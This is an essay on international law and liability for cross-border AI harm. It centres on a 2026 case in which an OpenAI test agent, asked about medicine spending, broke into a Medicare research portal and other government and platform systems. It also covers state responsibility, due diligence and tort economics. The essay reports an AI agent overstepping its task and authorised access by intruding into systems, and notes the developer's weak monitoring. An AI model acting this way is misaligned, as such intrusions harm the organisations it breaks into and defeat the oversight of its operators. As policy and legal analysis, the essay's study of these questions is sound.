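# International governance of AI risk when responsibility for harm is unclear

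## What is uncertain when an AI system does harm across a border?

International governance of AI risk means the laws, agreements and institutions through which states try to limit harm from artificial intelligence beyond their own territory. Most law on harm between countries starts from someone's responsibility, which can mean that a person or state caused the harm, is at fault for it, or has a duty to prevent or repair it. With AI, these kinds of responsibility can easily fall on different parties. One company may train a model in one country, another may build a product on it in a second, and the damage may occur in a third, sometimes after the system took a step nobody requested. A 2026 intrusion into an Australian government website is a fairly simple example of this difficulty, and its timeline is now public in unusual detail.

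### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent, a system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as using websites and running code. Its task was to find out what Australia spends on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics, run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent and lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. The breach happened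 in the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, but most accounts date it to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a search it had begun after its agents attacked several other platforms in July. On 10 September it emailed the inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from access to discovery and another 30 from discovery to warning. Some of the delay was on the Australian side, since Services Australia's security team took almost 36 hours to see the email, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. According to Hollingworth (2026),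 in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, he described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure.

The damage was small. OpenAI says the agent read some of the portal's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The government also found no sign of access to personal information. There were also other targets. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that at least four Australian government websites were breached, and the premier of New South Wales disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database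 at the state's crime statistics bureau. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the response.

By early December Australia had responded with new policy but had not prosecuted anyone. In October a bipartisan parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a "rapid review" by its own departments and accepted all of them. It also announced a new AI safety regulator and planned to bring legislation to parliament in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal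 penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### Four uncertainties

Some of what was unclear in September was plain fact: what the agent did, which of its steps opened the portal, what it read, where else it had been. Evidence settles questions of this kind, and the main obstacle is who holds it. Stone points out that AI companies have almost all the records an affected organisation would need. Services Australia could confirm that its portal had a weakness, but the agent's instructions and the record of its actions sat with OpenAI, whose chief executive has spoken of petabytes of logs to work through. (Courts have a partial way round missing evidence in the burden of proof, which determines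 who loses when nobody can prove what happened.)

Causation is a little harder to determine. The breach depended on the agent's own actions, an internet connection, weak safeguards, monitoring that failed to catch it, and a flaw in the government's portal. Removing almost any one of these would probably have prevented it. Investigators with complete logs could establish all five, but choosing one as *the* cause would still require a judgement about which one somebody ought to have prevented.

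That judgement belongs to a second, normative uncertainty about who fell short of a duty. The late warning is the clearest example. Nobody disputes that OpenAI knew in August and told Services Australia in September. More evidence would not show whether the 30-day wait was unlawful, because Australia seems to have had no deadline for a developer to give warning that its own model had got into somebody else's system. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". That finding is based on what the government expected of the company, but a court would need a legal standard that was in force at the time.

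The intrusion raises the same problem in criminal law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. He named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence, but thought AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so in law it can neither intend nor know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge by the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expected to be very difficult where the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, wanted a prosecution anyway, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the incident by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Hattie and Walsh could both be right, because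 Walsh's complaint is about carelessness and the offence Hattie had in mind requires intention or knowledge. Internal messages might help a prosecutor if they showed that staff knew what was likely to happen, but only a legislature could extend the offence to carelessness. One of the 18 recommendations is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm when the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

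Jurisdiction is also uncertain, and it involves three questions: whose law governs the act, whose courts may hear the case, and who can enforce the result. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but even with one victim and one false statement, it was unclear which court had jurisdiction and which law applied. Establishing where the computers were and where the damage occurred does not settle such questions, because a rule is still needed to determine which place counts. One common rule applies the law of the place where the damage occurred. This works tolerably when the damage is in one place, such as to a server in Australia, but when a system harms people in twenty countries at once, the rule can result in twenty sets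 of law with different standards of compensation.

Enforcement depends more on a country's leverage over the company than on legal doctrine. Australia had plenty of leverage over OpenAI, which has staff and lobbyists there and still needs official approval for its planned data centre in Sydney. A small country where OpenAI had no office, assets or plans would have had much less. Even Australia has to consider how the US government will react, since its social media laws have already angered the Trump administration.

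The fourth uncertainty is who can put things right and who should pay for it. Some of the responsibility for repairs was clear at once, because Services Australia had to repair its own portal whoever was to blame, and only OpenAI could search OpenAI's logs. The cost was unclear. Stone asked how much staff time the response had taken, whether the agency had brought in outside help and what other work had to wait, and nobody could say. Evidence could establish the cost and who has the means to pay it. The second is easy to establish in this case, but would be much harder if the party at fault were a small firm without insurance. Whether the company owes the agency anything is a question of liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, and settling it requires a rule. Tran points out that a firm's insurer can pay a victim before anyone works out which link in a long supply chain was at fault. However,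 insurance markets and courts are weak in many of the countries where victims may live.

So more evidence would settle the factual uncertainty and narrow the remedial one, but it would do little to resolve the other two, which need different rule-makers. The Australian parliament can set a reporting deadline or create an offence by itself, but it cannot decide alone whether an American court will apply Australian law or whether American authorities will help to collect a fine.

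### Developers, deployers, users, host states

Several parties usually stand between a model and the person it harms. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to use, often inside its own product, and a user gives it a task. The host state is the country where the developer or deployer works and whose law it has to obey. Treating a company's act as the act of its state takes a further legal step, called attribution. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, so there was no second company to blame. The host state was the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. It argues that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political choice if a Russian or Chinese company's system had done the same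 thing.

Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an open model from an American company, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The patients' own courts probably have jurisdiction over the local firm, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes the patients anything. The developer may argue that anyone selling medical advice should have tested for medical errors, and the local firm may argue that it could not see what was wrong inside a model it did not build. Both may be sincere and largely right.

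In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each individual by what they contributed and whether they have a good excuse, and he did not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who should have known better. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they neither did nor could have stopped. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that excuses each person inside it.

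The people involved in the Medicare breach on the OpenAI side include whoever designed the test, whoever allowed internet access, whoever was supposed to monitor the runs, and whoever chose to use a public inbox in September when the company had lobbyists who knew the ministers' offices. On the Australian side, they include the people who maintained the portal. An outsider cannot yet say how much each of them contributed. Crossing a border makes Thompson's problem of many hands worse because no single authority can compel all of these people to give evidence.

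### Is there a responsibility gap?

In the problem of many hands, too many parties could be held responsible for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create the opposite problem, a harm for which no one can be held responsible, which he called a responsibility gap.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
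2. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from experience, and its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, fully predict what it will do.
3. So there are things such a machine does over which neither its maker nor its operator has enough control.
4. For those things, neither of them is responsible.

Society can then give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms that the traditional idea of responsibility does not cover.

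In a 2007 article on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm a machine does, including the machine itself. He considered a weapon that picks its own targets and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose badly, and insofar as it does choose for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not select the target. Sparrow also ruled out the weapon, because holding something responsible involves being able to punish it, and he could make no sense of punishing a machine that cannot suffer. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can answer for each killing.

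The argument's weak point in a case like Medicare is the meaning of "predict". Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent asked about spending on medicines would break into that portal on that night, but people are often at fault for harms they could not have predicted in such detail. A builder who leaves a trench uncovered overnight can be at fault without knowing who will fall into it. Fault usually depends on whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and there is decent evidence that it was in this case. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had complained of unsatisfactory monitoring of tests months before another incident, which led the company to search its logs. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, objected to calling the agent's behaviour "misaligned", since the models are built to overcome obstacles.

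If that is right, most of the apparent gap in the Medicare case comes from an ordinary lack of evidence and rules. Outsiders do not know who at OpenAI was aware of what, and in June nobody had laid down how closely a developer must watch an agent with access to the internet. If both were supplied, there would very likely be someone to hold to account. Most other supposed gaps would probably also shrink a good deal under the same test.

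Some uncertainty would remain even if a developer followed every reasonable standard and kept perfect records, because its system could still do something harmful and new. PM&C's review says that even the companies building the technology don't know the full extent of the risks, which gives Matthias some support. A strict liability rule, under which a party pays without proof of carelessness, can get the victim compensated, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy. That leaves a real gap for criminal law, and for anyone who thinks victims are owed more than money. The gap should be widest the first time a given kind of failure occurs. After the disclosures of 2026, for example, no developer can plausibly call it unforeseeable that an agent sent to look something up might break into a computer to find it.

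### Blame, prevention and the forms of international action

Part of the confusion over responsibility comes from conflating two questions that need different information. The first is whether a particular person or organisation did wrong, which requires a known act, someone who can answer for it, and a standard that applied when it happened. The second is who is well placed to make the next harm less likely, which can be a party that did nothing wrong. Australia made progress on the second question but not the first. Within seven weeks of the Prime Minister's disclosure, the government had accepted 18 recommendations, although no court had found anybody at fault. But blame can also help with prevention, because companies take more care when carelessness has consequences for them. PM&C's review calls for incentives for safety "backed by meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". A system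 that gave up on blame altogether might therefore prevent less harm.

States can act together in several ways, which differ mostly in who is bound and by what. A treaty is a written agreement under international law that creates legal duties only for the states that consent to it. In a non-binding declaration, governments announce shared aims without taking on legal duties, which makes it quicker to negotiate and easier to ignore. In a regulatory network, national regulators cooperate regularly without a treaty. They share information and agree on methods, and each then acts under its domestic powers. An international organisation is a standing body, usually created by treaty, with its own staff, budget and legal personality. It can do only what its member states have empowered it to do.

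In the Medicare case, a treaty could have obliged the United States to make its developers warn foreign governments within a fixed number of days. A declaration would have given Albanese a published promise to cite at the United Nations, but no means of enforcing it. With a network, an American official who learned of the breach might have known whom to call in Canberra, provided that some American regulator had the power to learn of it. An international organisation could have sent its own investigators if its members had given it the right to see a private company's logs.

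## When is a state responsible for what its AI companies do?

After the Medicare breach became public, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported that Albanese had warned the company, not the government that hosts it. International law offers two ways to hold a government responsible for harm that a private company does abroad. The injured state can show that the company's act legally counts as the host state's own, or that the host state failed in a duty of its own, usually a duty to take reasonable steps to stop the harm. The first almost never works for a private AI developer. The second is more promising, but its rules grew out of cases about smoke, mines and rivers, and governments disagree about whether they apply to computer networks.

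### Breach and attribution

The basic text is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, treats much of them as customary law. Customary law binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, which can include a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations.

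The Articles do not set out the obligations that a state must breach to be responsible. A claimant has to find one elsewhere, and under Article 13 it must have bound the state at the time. Australia would have trouble finding one even if an American government unit had broken into the portal. It would probably rely on its sovereignty, or on the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. But reading some files is not coercive, international law does not prohibit espionage as such, and the United Kingdom denies that a cyber operation can be unlawful merely because it violates sovereignty. A small intrusion may therefore breach no obligation, whoever carried it out. If an obligation does exist, the United States cannot defend itself by arguing that the conduct was lawful under American law, because under Article 3 international law determines whether an act is wrongful.

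Attribution has several grounds, four of which matter for AI. Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, armies, courts and the agencies of a federal unit such as California. Under Article 7, an organ's act remains the state's act even if the organ exceeded its authority or ignored instructions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that Article 4 is the right starting point when a military cyber command uses an autonomous system, because it then does not matter who or what carried out the act. That seems correct, and it means that a government cannot avoid responsibility for its own AI agent by saying it lost control of it. The stakes are also highest in such military uses. Just Security, a law and policy site, warned in August 2026 that losing control of agents sent against real targets could lead to escalation.

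Article 5 extends attribution to private bodies that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a company running a prison. An AI firm that decided visa applications under a statute might qualify while doing so, but building and testing a general-purpose model is ordinary business. Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control "in carrying out the conduct". Under Article 11, a state can also take on conduct after the event by acknowledging and adopting it, which requires much more than defending a company in public. The classic example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. At first Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but once its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation became Iran's own act.

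### The control tests

Most of the argument about private actors concerns the word "control" in Article 8, which lawyers interpret using a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The United States had supported the contras, who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, and Nicaragua tried to hold it responsible for contra atrocities. The Court refused to do so. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* recalls, financing, organising and equipping the force, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including mining Nicaraguan waters and arming the contras.

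The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Its appeals chamber had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of the Yugoslav state, and it held that "overall control" is enough for an organised and hierarchical group. Under this test, the state must help to organise or plan the group's military activity as well as pay and equip it, but need not direct each operation. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test for state responsibility.

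A claimant would prefer the Tadić test because a company is organised and hierarchical. The claim would probably still fail for a typical developer, because a state does not plan a company's operations by regulating it, buying its products or testing its models before release. A claim about a runaway agent is even harder to prove. Article 8 is about persons, so the claimant has to show that the state controlled the developer, rather than the agent, while the harmful act took place, even though the developer did not direct that act. A government can hardly have had effective control of an intrusion that the company running the agent did not know about.

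Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that the actions of AI agents are "not directly attributable to a state". This is right for private agents but too broad given Article 4, which covers state organs. Cases between the two are harder, such as when a government hires a company to probe one foreign network with an agent, and the agent breaks into a second network on its own. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, the state's responsibility depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and lawyers could disagree about that.

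### What a responsible state owes

A responsible state must stop the wrongful act and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation, which can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, and satisfaction is a gesture such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology. If the United States were responsible for the Medicare breach, compensation might amount to the cost of Australia's response, and satisfaction would probably matter more. OpenAI apologized for the breach, calling it "a new kind of cyber incident" according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), but this would not count as satisfaction because the apology came from a company. Under Article 39, reparation also depends on the injured state's own negligence,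 so the weakness in the portal and the unread email would both be relevant.

An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the responsible state until that state complies. This is the riskiest part of the Articles to use when responsibility is unclear, because countermeasures are lawful only against a state that is responsible. A government that gets attribution wrong commits a wrongful act itself. The Lowy Institute points out that Australia had weeks to investigate, whereas leaders in a more acute crisis may have minutes to decide whether an act warrants a response.

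### The state's own failure

Alternatively, a state can be responsible for how it regulated a company rather than for what the company did. The International Court of Justice made clear in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that if a state has a duty to regulate private actors and fails to do so, the failure is the state's own omission, and the private conduct need not be attributed to it.

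This line of law goes back to a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The smelter was private, but Canada had agreed by treaty to accept responsibility for the damage. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence was "clear and convincing". The tribunal awarded compensation for past damage and also set detailed rules to limit the smelter's emissions.

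The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is more useful for AI because it shows that a court can hold a state responsible without knowing who the main wrongdoer was. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and it held Albania responsible for failing to warn approaching ships. It said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Because a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof hard to get, the Court allowed the United Kingdom to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, though the presence of the mines in Albanian waters was not enough by itself to show that Albania knew about them.

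In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on a river the two countries share. The Court said that a state's duty of prevention requires it to use "all the means at its disposal", which includes enforcing rules vigilantly as well as adopting them. It also required an environmental impact assessment where a project might do significant harm across the border. Uruguay breached its procedural duties by failing to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills. The evidence did not show that Uruguay had failed in its duty to prevent pollution, so the Court declared the procedural breach but awarded Argentina no money. Such procedural duties are attractive for AI because a court can decide whether a government gave notice without working out what an AI system did or why.

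The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility, turned these ideas into a general scheme of prior authorisation, risk assessment, notification and consultation. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm through their "physical consequences". They would clearly cover an AI agent opening a dam, but probably not one copying files, unless "physical" is read broadly enough to include what happens on a server.

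The duty to prevent harm depends on three conditions.

*Significant harm* is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, according to the Commission's commentary. The *risk* of such harm triggers the duty, so a state can have the duty before any harm occurs. The International Court of Justice judges risk by probability and severity together, and expects more care as they increase. The Commission's definition of risk also covers a low probability of disastrous harm.

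*Foreseeability* concerns what the state knew or should have found out. Just Security sees a gap in state responsibility because it usually arises for foreseeable harms, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable. The gap is probably narrower than this suggests, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as with a developer's fault. Under the climate opinion, a state must also look for the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, and it cannot disregard "plausible indications of potential risks" just because the science is incomplete.

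*Capacity* determines how much a state must do. A rich state with strong institutions must do more than a poor one, and a state that cannot obtain or act on the relevant science may not be at fault for failing to prevent the harm. Differences in capacity matter less for frontier AI than for pollution, because the main host states are among the most capable. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive from June 2026, the same month as the Medicare breach, that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which effectively disabled them for every customer. The directive shows that the US government can act quickly against a developer when it wants to, though restricting access to a product is much easier than supervising tests inside a company.

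*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree on how likely that is. The climate opinion, issued a few months later, only partly supports this argument. The Court treated precaution as a guide to how much care an existing duty requires, and did not announce a separate duty to regulate any technology that might prove catastrophic. The right to life also provides limited support, because it is contested how far a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory. The Commission's concern with improbable disasters may be a better basis for the paper's conclusion.

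### How far the climate opinion carries over

Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one is the fullest recent statement of the law on harm with many contributors. In outline, its account of due diligence is easy to apply to AI. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, not of result, so a state that takes all the measures within its power is not responsible if harm still occurs. The duty requires legislation, administrative procedures, enforcement and enough vigilance to make them work. Non-binding standards help to define what is reasonable, so a voluntary code on AI could later count against a government that ignored it.

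The first doubt is whether the duty extends beyond the environment. The Court framed it as a duty to prevent significant *environmental* harm, and Völkerrechtsblog notes that the Court's earlier judgments on the harm-prevention rule all arose from disputes over cross-border environmental impacts. Corfu Channel is the best support for a broader duty, since it concerned a minefield. But Albania knew about the mines, and its duty was to act on known harm. AI governance mostly needs the further duty found in the environmental cases, which is to assess and regulate risks in advance.

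The state of the science also differs. The Court called the standard of care for climate change "stringent" because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the risk beyond dispute. AI has no comparable record, so for now a court would probably require less of states on AI than on emissions. The UN has created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its assessments may in time make it harder for governments to say they could not have known the risks.

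The Court held that a breach does not depend on proof of damage, but that reparation does, and that reparation also requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It rejected some states' argument that nobody could prove causation for climate damage, and others' argument that courts should presume it. Foster, a law professor at the University of Auckland, reads the opinion as outlining a way to prove causation (Foster, 2025). The International Law Blog (2026) separates two questions that a claimant has to answer in AI cases: whether the harm would have occurred without the conduct, and whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

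For an AI incident, the physical chain of causation may be easier to prove than for a flood, because logs can show which agent did what. The link between the state's failure and the harm is harder to prove. Australia would have to show that reasonable American regulation would have prevented the intrusion, which logs don't record. In the 2007 genocide case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia's compliance would have averted it.

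The opinion is more encouraging about harms to which several states contribute. An injured state may pursue one responsible state without the others, and a court can allocate parts of the damage among them. The Court relied on its 2022 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, in which it awarded global sums because exact proof of the damage was missing. This could help where a model comes from one country, runs on servers in a second and reaches victims through a deployer in a third. Each state would answer for any failure of care of its own. Climate claimants can consult records of every country's emissions, but there is no such inventory for AI. If a thousand users in thirty countries misuse a model that anyone can download, a court may divide the damage among the responsible states but would have very little basis for setting each one's share.

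### Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace?

Even for ordinary hacking, governments have not settled whether the duty is binding. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group presented this as a voluntary norm, and governments disagree largely about whether that implies there is no binding duty.

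The Netherlands and France in 2019, and Germany and Japan in 2021, said that international law requires states to exercise due diligence, including over cyber operations. They reasoned that a state's general duty regarding its territory still applies when a new technology arrives. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation. Israel and New Zealand in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2021 also doubted that a binding cyber rule had formed. The United Kingdom argued that states would not have described due diligence as a non-binding norm if they already thought it was law. China's 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace said more firmly that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine other states' security. Australia's published position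 is that a state which knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should take reasonable steps" to do so.

The Dutch and French side has the better argument about known harm, because the ruling in Corfu Channel did not depend on the harm involving the sea or explosives. It would be odd if a government had to warn ships about mines but did not have to warn anyone about an attack it knew was coming from a server on its soil. But custom depends on what states accept, and several important ones do not accept this. Most of the positions on both sides also concern operations that a state already knows about, so a government can endorse due diligence in cyberspace without agreeing that it has to license or inspect AI developers in advance. Writing about AI tends to blur this distinction. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose policy brief underlies the Just Security article,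 lists preventing cross-border harm among the things governments must do, while the article says only that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care over agents.

### The Medicare breach as a claim against the United States

Based on the public facts, the intrusion was not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company that was training an internal model for its own purposes, and there is no sign that any official directed the training run or endorsed it afterwards. Modest changes to those facts would lead to a different conclusion.

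| Changed fact | Rule | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A US military or intelligence unit was running the agent | Articles 4 and 7 | The intrusion is an act of the United States, even if the agent exceeded its instructions |
| US law had given OpenAI a public function, and the agent was performing it | Article 5 | The same |
| Officials told OpenAI to obtain the data, or directed that particular run | Article 8 | The intrusion is an act of the United States |
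| Washington endorsed the intrusion as its own and made use of the data | Article 11 | The act becomes American to the extent of the endorsement |
| Officials knew that agents were breaking into foreign systems and did nothing | Due diligence | The intrusion stays private, but the failure to act may be a breach |

Australia would have trouble proving some of these. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can hold all the evidence needed for attribution without disclosing any of it at home, and a foreign government is unlikely to see more. Even if Australia established attribution, it would still have to identify an obligation that the intrusion breached.

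A due diligence claim avoids the problem of attribution but has its own weaknesses. If the duty covers only known harm, the claim probably fails, because OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and nothing public suggests that American officials knew earlier. If the duty also requires states to regulate foreseeable risks, Australia could argue that the United States could have set rules for testing agents with internet access but did not. The actual damage was small, which would limit any compensation. But the duty depends on the risk, and the risk from a capable agent with weak safeguards was much larger than the damage done that night in June. The claim would be arguable, but the law is disputed at almost every step. Australia could also struggle to find a court to hear it, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction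 during the Nicaragua case.

Foreseeability is the part of the claim most likely to change. In June 2026 an American official could perhaps have claimed surprise at the break-in, but after that year's disclosures neither a host state nor a developer can do so. If an American developer's agent shut down a foreign hospital network in 2027 and the US government still had no rules on how developers supervise such tests, the injured state would have a much stronger case on harm, foreseeability and capacity. It would still have to persuade a court, or the United States, that the duty exists.

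## How can liability law work when nobody can prove who caused the harm?

Anyone harmed by an AI agent is more likely to sue the company behind it than to rely on a claim between states. These lawsuits fall under tort law, the part of national law that makes people pay for certain harms to others. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, and sometimes even the defendant does not know whether it did. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

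### Liability as an incentive

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. A well-known test of carelessness comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. In the version of this "Hand formula" that economists use, PL is the reduction in expected loss that the precaution would bring.

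Suppose a developer could spend $4 million to monitor its agents properly during a test, which would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 3%. Expected harm would fall by $7 million, from $10 million to $3 million. That reduction exceeds the cost of the monitoring, so a developer that omits the monitoring is negligent.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the harm happens anyway. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whether or not it took the precaution. Both rules work when victims can always prove their case and the developer can always pay, but they start to fail when either condition does not hold. The table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, including the $4 million precaution if the developer takes it.

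| Situation | Strict liability: skips it | Strict liability: takes it | Negligence: skips it | Negligence: takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can always prove their case and the developer can pay | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Victims can prove their case 30% of the time | 3 | 4.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Victims can always prove their case, but the developer has only $50 million | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 |

When causation can be proved only 30% of the time, a $4 million precaution saves a strictly liable developer $2.1 million instead of $7 million, so the developer skips it. A developer with only $50 million to lose also skips it, even if proof is always available, because the precaution saves it only $3.5 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer still skips the precaution when proof is scarce. But the developer with $50 million takes it, because taking care removes its whole expected loss of $5 million.

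Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes this point with larger numbers. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the damage would bankrupt the developer either way, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find it not liable because it took extra care. But this works only if the court can recognise reasonable care, and in the smaller example a developer with less than $40 million would skip the precaution under either rule.

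Strict liability is better than negligence at discouraging activities that are too risky even when done carefully, an advantage that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful developer in the example still leaves other people with $3 million of expected harm per test. If each test is worth $5 million to the developer, under negligence it will pay $4 million for monitoring and go ahead, although the total cost, including the expected harm, is $7 million. Strict liability would make it cancel the test because it would have to pay for the harm as well.

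Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks this matters a great deal for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent some failures, and in those cases a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. That is probably right as legal doctrine. But a claimant would have to persuade a jury that a product with millions of satisfied users should never have gone on sale, which is much harder than pointing to a missing safeguard.

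Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability is a better tool than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and administrative costs. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, which is generally true of AI developers. It is also often cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm has happened. Regulation has the advantage when injurers cannot pay or are unlikely to be sued, which are the two problems in the table. A regulator could require the monitoring if it knew roughly what monitoring costs and achieves. Shavell concluded that activities with major hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal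 Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both generally works better.

### Five remedies for missing proof

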